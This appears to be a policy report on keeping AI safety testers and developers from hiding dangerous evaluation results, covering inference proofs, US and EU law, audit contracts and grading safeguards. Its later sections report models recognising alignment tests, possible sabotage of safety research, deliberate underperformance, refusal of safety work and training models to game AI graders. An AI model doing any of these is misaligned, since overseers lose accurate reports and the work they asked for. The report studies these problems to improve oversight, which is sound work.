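The hardware and settings differ, so the table shows only the rough trend. A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost about $16,000, much less than in Schnabl and colleagues' CPU enclave. But Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, and a single Cybench attempt can use 2.5 million.

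Both systems prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model instead of the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A regulator would want the developer to release the version that the tester examined.

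Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. They therefore suit models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by Solberg's account it doesn't check random sampling and accepts replies that have been cut short. A tester could therefore hide a model's success by ending the transcript just before it. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the point where it stops, and uses a seed that the developer didn't choose.

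A regulator can save money by asking for proof of only part of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the developer commits to the whole calculation in chunks before learning which ones it will have to prove. Proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22 percent of the time needed to prove all of them. A developer who tampers with one chunk in the middle has at least an 85 percent chance of escaping a single check, but one who does this every time would almost certainly be caught within a few dozen checks.

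Proving that an attempt succeeded or failed can be harder than proving what the model wrote. South and colleagues point out that for a programming test, a fully private proof would also have to cover running the model's code and checking its output. For an attack on a hospital's network, it would have to cover the network too. Until such a proof is practical, the regulator can get proof that the model typed a password but needs other evidence that the server rejected it.

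## What must AI testers keep, file and publish today?

AI laws require very little of outside testers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union impose their duties on developers, and the three American laws mostly require summaries. A tester who deletes 60 transcripts of successful break-ins may breach a contract or commit fraud, but none of the three state AI laws sets a penalty for the tester.

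### Three American laws

The state laws share much of their wording. They cover "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They mainly address catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

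The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks, and a report on each new model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is nearly identical on these points. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit.

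| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published with each new model | Summary of risk assessments and results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Sent to the state unasked | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report |
| Kept by the developer | Whatever it redacts from published documents, for 5 years | Same | Same, plus the full audit report for as long as a model is deployed and 5 years more |
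| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million each | Same as New York |

None of the three requires anyone to keep raw results, let alone file them. The five-year rule applies only to information that a developer blacks out of a document it publishes. Suppose a developer tests its model 500 times on a copy of a hospital's network and publishes a one-line summary with nothing blacked out. It could delete all 500 transcripts the next day without breaking that rule.

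The duty to report incidents doesn't fill this gap. The definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly covers events that have already caused harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Seventy break-ins to a copy of a hospital's network would therefore not count.

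A developer that leaves the break-ins out of its summary still takes a legal risk. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a summary that reports the failed break-in attempts but omits the successful ones could well be misleading. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that didn't know its tester had hidden something could probably rely on this exception. A developer that had paid the tester to hide it could not, but the state would first have to find out about the payment.

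The laws contain even less about destroying records. Each lists the violations that lead to the main fines, such as failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement or failing to report an incident, but none lists failing to keep a record. Other laws on fraud or obstruction may apply. All three lists do include breaking the developer's own published framework, so if a developer promises in its framework to keep every transcript for five years, the state can fine it for deleting them early.

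### The clause that New York dropped

New York nearly had a stronger rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), an earlier version of the law, would have required developers to record the specific tests and results they used in their safety assessments, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep this record for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

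The clause is no longer in the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes in March 2026. They repealed the whole article and replaced it with one close to California's law. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

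The earlier text banned developers from knowingly making materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the required documents. The final text bans only misleading statements. An omission can still make a statement misleading, but a prosecutor now has to identify the statement and show how the omission changed its meaning.

The lost clause applied only "as and when reasonably possible" and only to the tests behind a safety assessment, so a developer could have run other tests in private. It also did not clearly require a transcript of every attempt. But a regulator could have used the record to rerun the tests and check the developer's figures. To prevent this, a developer would have had to falsify or destroy a record that the law required it to keep.

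A similar requirement could return without a new law. The office that will administer the act, part of New York's Department of Financial Services, may consider further reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. It is uncertain whether the office could also require raw results to be kept, since the act mentions reporting and publication but not storage.

### An auditor who may not take notes

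From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as the only third-party audit requirement in an American AI law. A version of California's bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law doesn't require them.

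The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks, risk assessments and public statements. The auditor therefore collects mostly evidence about conduct, which Kessler's model suggests is cheaper to collect honestly than evidence about capabilities. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. That rules out an open bonus for a clean report. The ban on result-based pay applies only to payments by the developer, so it doesn't stop the state from offering a reward for a proven violation.

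But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, however, the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal or retention of materials.

These restrictions can turn hard evidence into soft information. Suppose the auditor reads 70 transcripts of successful break-ins that the developer's public summary left out. If the auditor can't take copies and the developer later deletes the files, the auditor has only a memory of them. The developer can say that the auditor misread them, and a court would have to decide whom to believe. An honest auditor could reduce this problem by recording a fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint doesn't reveal what the file contains, so the developer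 would have trouble objecting on grounds of secrecy.

The audit report also reaches the state through the developer. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. Another part of the law exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them. The legislature evidently expected that it might, but the audit provisions don't require anyone to hand them over.

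An auditor who hides a finding faces no fine under the act, because the listed penalties apply to developers. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results, and the report must describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed. A false certificate could lead to a lawsuit under other laws or ruin the auditor's reputation. But the act sets no period for keeping working papers, and developers may often not let the auditor keep any.

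Other American governments are considering audits. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft in Congress under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that developers hire to audit them. A dishonest auditor could then lose its licence. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

### What Europe can demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks and reduce those risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act, which gives them a strong incentive to sign. Developers who don't sign must show compliance another way.

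Under the Code, a developer files a Safety and Security Model Report with the EU's AI Office before it puts a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report describes how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the model's risks. Developers of these models must also keep additional technical documentation under Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter, according to the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025).

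By the time a developer learns of a serious incident, information that might explain it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented", according to the safety chapter reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Signatories therefore accept that they need to document relevant information beforehand. The same reasoning supports keeping test records before anyone knows which ones will matter.

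The chapter requires developers to run a full risk assessment before release and after certain changes. Between these assessments, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which don't have to meet Appendix 3's standards for rigorous evaluation. This saves effort, but the first sign of a dangerous ability may well appear in a lighter test.

Appendix 3 also requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators assess its model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The requirement doesn't apply if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or if the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They have to follow strict security and confidentiality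 rules. The Code leaves much about "adequate" access open, so the developer and evaluators still have to settle the details in a contract.

Europe's main advantage over the American states is that it can make further demands of developers later. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, powers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If a developer leaves a bad result out of the Model Report, the Commission can still ask for the test records, and the developer then has to produce them, refuse, lie or explain why they no longer exist.

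The Commission has to know what to ask for, though, and it needs staff who can understand the answer. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, because they considered existing legal protection inadequate. An insider who can tell the Commission which test runs to ask for may be more useful than a general power to request documents.

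### Are the fines large enough?

In the earlier example of a $500 million release and a small testing organisation, the regulator needed an expected penalty of $300 million to remove the developer's gain from concealment. A fine of $3 million, the highest for a single violation in New York or Illinois, is 1 percent of that amount. New York's original maximum of $30 million would have been 10 percent. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a developer caught hiding a result would also face bad publicity and possibly lawsuits. But the fines alone won't deter a company with that much at stake.

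European fines can be much larger. They can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. A 50 percent chance of paying it would mean an expected fine of $300 million, the same amount as in the example. The actual chance is probably much lower, because the Commission would have to discover the concealment and then decide it deserved the maximum.

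All these fines fall on developers, so they work best when the developer takes part in the concealment. They do not deter a tester who hides a finding alone, hoping for another contract, while the developer believes the model passed.

### If the contract forbids it

Contracts set most of the terms that the law leaves open, including who approves publication, what the tester may say if the developer refuses approval, and what the tester keeps. There is no standard contract, though Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

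A developer has a fair claim to read a report before publication, because it may spot an error or a detail that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual mistakes without undue influence over the conclusions. That distinction can be hard to enforce. The Monsanto manager who had Industrial Bio-Test soften its wording on tumours could have called the change a correction. If the tester has to keep its first draft and the developer's comments, a regulator can at least see what changed and who asked for it.

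A right to block publication is more serious, especially if it extends to what the tester can tell the regulator. In the supplier example, suppose the supervisor's contract with the agent forbids him to disclose his findings, even to the principal, and breaking it would cost him 10. The reward for proof must now cover that loss as well as the bribe, so it rises from 32 to 42. This is more than the 40 the principal saves on the price, so the expected cost rises to 100.6 and the principal does better with no supervisor.

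Legislatures could make such clauses unenforceable against a tester who reports to a regulator. California and Illinois already have a similar rule for employees, which bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The rule covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It seems designed for the developer's own staff, so an outside tester who does the same work is probably not covered. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

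Even without a change in the law, a tester can negotiate three terms before starting work. First, the developer may delay publication for a fixed period but not prevent it. Second, the tester may always tell the regulator what it found, and may tell the public that a report exists if the developer blocks it. Third, the tester keeps either the records or digital fingerprints of them. The second term is useful even if nobody invokes it, because without it the public can't tell whether a report was blocked or no test took place.

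### What evaluators are asked to share

Governments' AI institutes have begun to publish advice on reporting. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series by members of an international network of these institutes, the default is to share as much as possible. At a minimum, evaluators should explain:

- what the test is meant to measure, and for which uses of the model
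- how they ran and scored it
- which version of the model they tested, and with what settings
- how uncertain the results are, and where they may not apply
- any conflicts of interest, including ties to the developer

The post suggests giving different readers different levels of detail. The public might get a description of a dangerous test without its contents, governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and the developer might need the full details to fix a weakness. Evaluators should also hold back some test questions, because developers might otherwise train future models on them. This is a sensible answer to the worry that openness helps attackers, but it depends on contracts that let testers share results with governments.

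The advice is meant for honest evaluators, and much of it offers little protection against dishonest ones. For example, it recommends that nearly every evaluation include a confidence interval, a range that reflects chance variation. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would have a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent. But the interval doesn't account for missing transcripts. If a tester deletes the transcripts of 60 of the 70 successes in the hospital test, the interval runs from about 1 to 4 percent, far below the true rate of 14 percent.

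The post also sets no period for keeping raw results, but it recommends giving enough detail for others to repeat a test where feasible, which would make some false reports easier to expose. Other voluntary advice has a similar aim. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices, from design to documentation, that may make evaluations more reproducible. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do.

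The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what those companies do or are considering, but sets no standards. It distinguishes three ways for an outsider to check a developer's work. In replication testing, the outsider reruns the developer's tests. In a methodology review, the outsider examines whether the tests measure the right thing, and in a holistic review, whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion about safety.

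Replication is the most useful of these checks against concealment. The Forum acknowledges that a methodology review can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test, and a holistic review depends on the documents the reviewer receives. Replication has often revealed mistakes in the original test, or scores that change with small differences in the prompt. But any rerun needs the model and records, and replication may also require technology that some developers can't share securely.

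According to the Forum, assessors usually repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold, but a tester can make a rerun less likely by falsifying a result. Suppose the threshold for concern is a success rate of 10 percent. An honest report of 9 percent would probably prompt a rerun, while a report of 2 percent when the true rate was 14 would be less likely to. Assessors should therefore choose some tests at random, including ones with reassuring results.

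### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditor saw and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this, ranging from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that can withstand deception.

At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. They recommend this level as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and assesses risks across the company as well as in one model. They suggest this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Depending on the level and purpose of the audit, the evidence can include the model's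 internals, training details, records of how the company used its computers, governance records and interviews with staff.

Auditors would take still less for granted at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues write that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research to make them so. Part of the technical difficulty is probably that an auditor can examine every file the company provides and still miss a test that ran on a computer nobody mentioned. Ruling that out would take something like Cankaya's guarded taps on every cable. There is also an organisational problem, because the Frontier Model Forum finds that few outside bodies can do rigorous and secure assessments even now.

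The levels describe how well an audit resists deception by the company, but not whether the auditor is honest. An AAL-4 auditor would know more than an AAL-1 auditor, so one who wanted to protect a developer would have more to hide. Brundage and colleagues deal with this separately, through oversight of auditors, disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. A cooling-off period might have delayed Paul Wright's return from Industrial Bio-Test to Monsanto.

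They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a change to the model. Expiry limits how long a developer can benefit from a false report. But if the same auditor does the next audit, the auditor and developer have another chance to make a deal.

### Where silence is enough

Hiding a test result is riskier for a developer where the law requires a record of it or gives someone the right to demand that record. The developer then has to withhold, falsify or destroy the record, and may have to explain why it is missing. Elsewhere, the developer can just leave the result out. The table compares what each side would have to do to hide a dangerous result.

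| Rule or practice | What the developer has to do | What an outside tester has to do |
|---|---|---|
| California's law and New York's final law | Leave the result out of the summary and risk a fine | Stay silent |
| New York's repealed clause | Fail to make a required record, or falsify or destroy it | Stay silent |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Withhold, falsify or destroy records that the auditor needs | Leave the finding out of a signed report |
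| EU law and the Code of Practice | Leave the result out of the Model Report, then withhold, falsify or destroy the records if the Commission asks for them | Stay silent |
| Voluntary reporting advice | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Contract that lets the developer block publication | Refuse permission | Obey the contract |

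## How much of AI testing rests on judgment that no record can settle?

A regulator may have proof of every command a model typed and every reply a server sent, and still not know whether the model could shut down a real hospital. To find out, the tester has to decide which tasks to set, how hard to push the model and what the results mean. A tester who makes all these decisions in the developer's favour can hide a danger even while keeping every transcript.

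### The layers of a finding

The statement "This model is too good at breaking into hospital networks to release" combines several claims, and a record supports some of them much better than others.

| Layer | In the hospital test | What a record can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | A copy of one network stands in for hospitals in general | Which task the tester chose, and when |
| Elicitation | The tester picks prompts, tools and a token budget | How much effort the tester made |
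| What the model did | 500 transcripts | All of it |
| Grading | 70 attempts count as break-ins | All of it, if a program decides |
| Inference to the world | Real attackers could do the same | Only which reasons the tester gave |
| Comparison with a threshold | 14 percent is above a limit of 10 percent | All of it, if someone set the number beforehand |

Logs, direct filing and proofs of execution protect the transcripts, and anyone with the transcripts can rerun a grading program. The tester has more freedom in the other layers. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when a company calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

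Elicitation alone can greatly change a result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that connects models to the games, according to MindStudio. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning from one call to the next, according to R&D World. With the adapter, it also played at least as efficiently as people do, by the measure in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores are genuine, but a tester who wanted the lower one could use the standard software and reasonably say that every model should get the same treatment.

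Scoring also leaves room for choice. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, it lowered the hallucination rate in its announcement (roughly, how often the model makes things up) from 4.2 to 2 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). It also lowered the figure for an older model from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. That may be true, but a reader who saw only the final page would not know that OpenAI had published different figures earlier that day.

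### Four cases

In a hacking exercise with a hidden flag, the transcripts and the verdicts are both hard evidence. The program that checks the flag can still pass an attempt for the wrong reason, such as when the model finds a solution file left in the test environment, so someone should read the successful transcripts. The bigger uncertainty is how well the exercise represents a real attack. A copy of a hospital's network has no security staff watching for alarms, and a determined attacker may use far more than 2.5 million tokens.

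A human study measures how much a model helps people. Suppose researchers give 60 people with no training in biology a laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen but uses harmless materials. Half may use the model and half only the internet. Twelve of the 30 with the model succeed, compared with six of the 30 without it. Instruments can record each success, and the researchers can keep every conversation with the model. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 20 percentage points runs from about −3 to 43, so even a complete record is consistent with both a model that doesn't help and one that helps a great deal. Experts also have to judge whether the harmless task is as hard as the real one, and whether a terrorist would be more persistent than a volunteer.

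The choice of comparison also matters. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This figure measures the newer model's advantage over the older one. Testers who ran a biology study with the same design could truthfully report that a new model adds almost nothing, even if both models are dangerous.

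Testers who work to a release schedule may have no time for human studies. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) relies on benchmarks and on tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that always refused. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout. An accurate report on any one of these variants could have badly misled a reader who cared about another.

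Tests for deceptive behaviour are meant to show what a model would do if it had the chance, which AISI considers a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave models the role of coding assistant in an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but two often refused safety-related work. Sabotage can be hard to confirm because a subtle bug in a safety tool may be deliberate or an ordinary mistake, and the transcript may look the same in both cases.

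Models also notice that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, during AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Suppose a model behaves well in 500 attempts but voices suspicion of a test in 480 of them. Normally, 500 clean attempts would rule out a rate of bad behaviour above 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If only the 20 attempts without voiced suspicion are a guide to ordinary use, they rule out only rates above 14 percent. The record can't show how much weight the other 480 deserve, because the model might have behaved well in them even without suspecting a test.

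Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models may also underperform on purpose, which the statistical audits in Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues' *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) can detect in naive cases.

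The softest of the four cases is a written argument that a model is safe to release, often called a safety case. A regulator can confirm that nobody has changed the text and that the test results it cites are genuine, but not that the argument covers every danger that matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Such an argument may also depend on the developer's word, which is soft information unless the tester can check it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 weren't misleading.

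| | Hacking task | Human study | Deception test | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Hard | Hard | Hard for actions, soft for motives | Hard for the text only |
| Grading | Hard | Hard if an instrument decides | Mostly judgment | Judgment |
| Inference | From a copied network to real ones | From volunteers to attackers | From tests to ordinary use | From known dangers to unknown ones |
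| Threshold | Can be a number | Can be a number | A number is possible but hard to justify | Judgment |

Official guidance is most detailed for the tests that already produce the hardest evidence. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, published advice for outside testers. Its *Best Practice* covers existing automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guidance excludes, among other things, the interpretation of results, red-teaming (attempts to get past a model's safeguards), tests of what a model tends to do, and human studies. The guidance also excludes tests of agents, though the network says many of its practices apply to them. None of the four cases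 above therefore falls fully within the guidance.

### Would another expert agree?

When nobody can check a judgment against the facts, a regulator can at least ask whether other experts would make the same one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) applied this check to proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

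Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a colleague from the other pair 53 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Afterwards, agreement across all 353 comparisons was 49 percent, so the discussions didn't produce a general consensus. Agreement reached 68 percent when the researcher felt strongly confident, but that was the case in only 65 comparisons.

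These percentages give a rough measure of accuracy. If one proposal really is better, and each researcher independently recognises it with probability p, two researchers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68 percent means that each is right 80 percent of the time, while 53 percent means about 62 percent. The estimate is too high if the researchers share a prejudice, because making the same mistakes also raises their agreement rate.

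For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had felt strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. Estimated agreement on these pairs was 77 percent. A stricter method, which uses only cases where a second researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 percent but covers 50 pairs. Picking clear cases is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but a safety tester can't do it, because the regulator needs an answer about the model being tested even when the case is unclear.

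*TASTE* may make experts look less reliable than they are. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Judging a research plan is also harder than deciding whether a transcript shows a break-in, so the results are a better guide to safety arguments than to hacking tests.

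AI graders did worse than the researchers. The best model, Fable 5, matched the benchmark's preferred answer 60 percent of the time, and the lowest-scoring model did so about 41 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error for guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. METR found a similar weakness, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

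Even abilities with checkable answers are getting harder to measure. METR expresses them as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours. Someone has to estimate how long people take to do such tasks, some of which no human tester has finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error in these human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A regulator can therefore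 trust the trend more than the level, which is what a threshold usually refers to.

### Is some softness unavoidable?

The case for thinking so has three premises:

1. Regulators need claims about what a model can or would do.
2. A record proves only what the model did in one test.
3. Getting from what it did to what it can or would do takes judgment.

If all three are true, part of every useful finding is soft, however good the record.

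A regulator could reject the first premise by making the test result itself the rule. It could restrict any model that succeeds in more than 10 percent of attempts at a listed task, as a driving examiner fails anyone who runs a red light without predicting whether that person will crash. The tester then only has to run the task and count the successes. Someone still has to judge whether success at the task is a good sign of danger, but the regulator can do this before anyone knows which developer the rule will hurt, which removes much of the opportunity for bribery. However, the rule will become outdated when attackers or models change, and someone will have to use judgment again to notice this.

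The second premise is too strong when a test reveals a harmful ability. If a model has broken into a copy of a network, it has shown that it can, and the regulator can reproduce the result. The premise is more convincing when the model failed, because a record of failures never rules out that a better prompt would have succeeded. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, would object that the record needn't be limited to behaviour. They compare today's outside testing to biology without a microscope, and want testers to examine a model's internal activity, which might reveal harmful abilities that it never displayed. They also admit that even developers have limited insight into how their models work. For now, interpreting a model's internal activity takes as much judgment as interpreting transcripts of its behaviour.

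The most interesting objection is to the third premise. Scientists routinely generalize from samples, and later observations show whether they were right. Testers' judgments could be checked in the same way if they stated them as probabilities. Although no single forecast could be proved wrong, a large enough set could be. Suppose a tester examines 40 models over several years and gives each a 5 percent chance that another team will elicit a dangerous ability within six months. If the forecasts are accurate, this should happen with about two of the models. If it happens with ten, the tester was either incompetent or dishonest, since honest and accurate forecasts would be that far off only about once in 50,000 times, assuming the cases are independent.

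Checking testers' judgments against later results takes a long time, and someone has to keep testing the models after release. It is also little use for catastrophes, because regulators hope there will never be any to count. But it shows that there can be evidence of how good a judgment was, even if that evidence arrives late.

The argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. It takes little judgment to recognize a danger that a test has demonstrated, but a reassuring report always relies on some, and a tester who wants to protect a developer will write that kind of report.

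### Ways to discipline judgment

The most common proposal is to set thresholds before testing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR investigated the company and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it.

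Everyone in this dispute knew the number in advance, but they disagree about how to measure progress and what words such as "expect" and "plausibly" require. Anthropic could have avoided part of the problem by also deciding how to treat uncertainty. The threshold would have been crossed earlier under a rule that applied once 2 could not be ruled out than under one that applied once the estimate reached 2.

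A threshold also needs a list of the tests that count towards it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess each threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". This helps if OpenAI sorted the tests before it had the results, because a developer who sorts them afterwards can move a test with an alarming result to the informational group.

Blind duplicate grading is more effective than it might appear. Suppose that 58 of the 500 hospital attempts are clear successes and 24 are borderline, for example because the model reached the patient records but couldn't open them. An honest grader passes about half of the borderline attempts and reports 70 successes, or 14 percent. A grader who wants to help the developer fails all 24 and reports 58, or 11.6 percent. If the threshold is 12 percent, the grading of the borderline attempts determines whether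 the model exceeds it, and the biased grader can defend every verdict.

A second person can grade the same attempts without seeing the first verdicts. Two honest graders would disagree on about 12 of the 24 borderline attempts, roughly six in each direction. The biased grader would also disagree with an honest one on about 12, but always in the developer's favour. The chance of 12 honest disagreements all favouring the developer is 1 in 4,096. The pattern of disagreements therefore gives the regulator evidence of bias, even though it can't prove that any one verdict was wrong.

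The first grader may simply be strict about what counts as a success. To find out, the regulator can mix in transcripts from other developers' models, with the names removed. A strict grader will apply the same standard to all of them, but a bribed grader who can't tell the models apart won't know which verdicts to distort. The graders also have to work separately. Baig and colleagues' researchers could correct each other's misreadings by talking, but in a safety test that would let one grader persuade the other to change a verdict. It is better to record both sets of verdicts before the graders discuss them.

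AI graders are cheaper than human ones, and a tester can freeze one by fixing its version, instructions and settings before the test. Anyone with the same grader can then rerun it to check what verdicts it gives, as far as the computation is repeatable. The network's guidance recommends checking an AI grader against human verdicts on a representative sample and keeping a log of its work. If the grader's errors are stable, the regulator can correct for them. Suppose the sample shows that it passes 80 percent of real successes and 1 percent of failures. If 70 of 500 attempts really succeed, the grader will report about 60 successes, or 12 percent, and the regulator can work back to the true rate of 14 percent.

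Freezing a grader also preserves its weaknesses. A developer who knows which grader the regulator will use can train a model to write answers that the grader scores highly. The error rates from last year's sample will then be wrong, and correcting scores with them will make a bad estimate look precise. The tester should therefore repeat the human check for each new model, and the regulator could keep a second grader secret.

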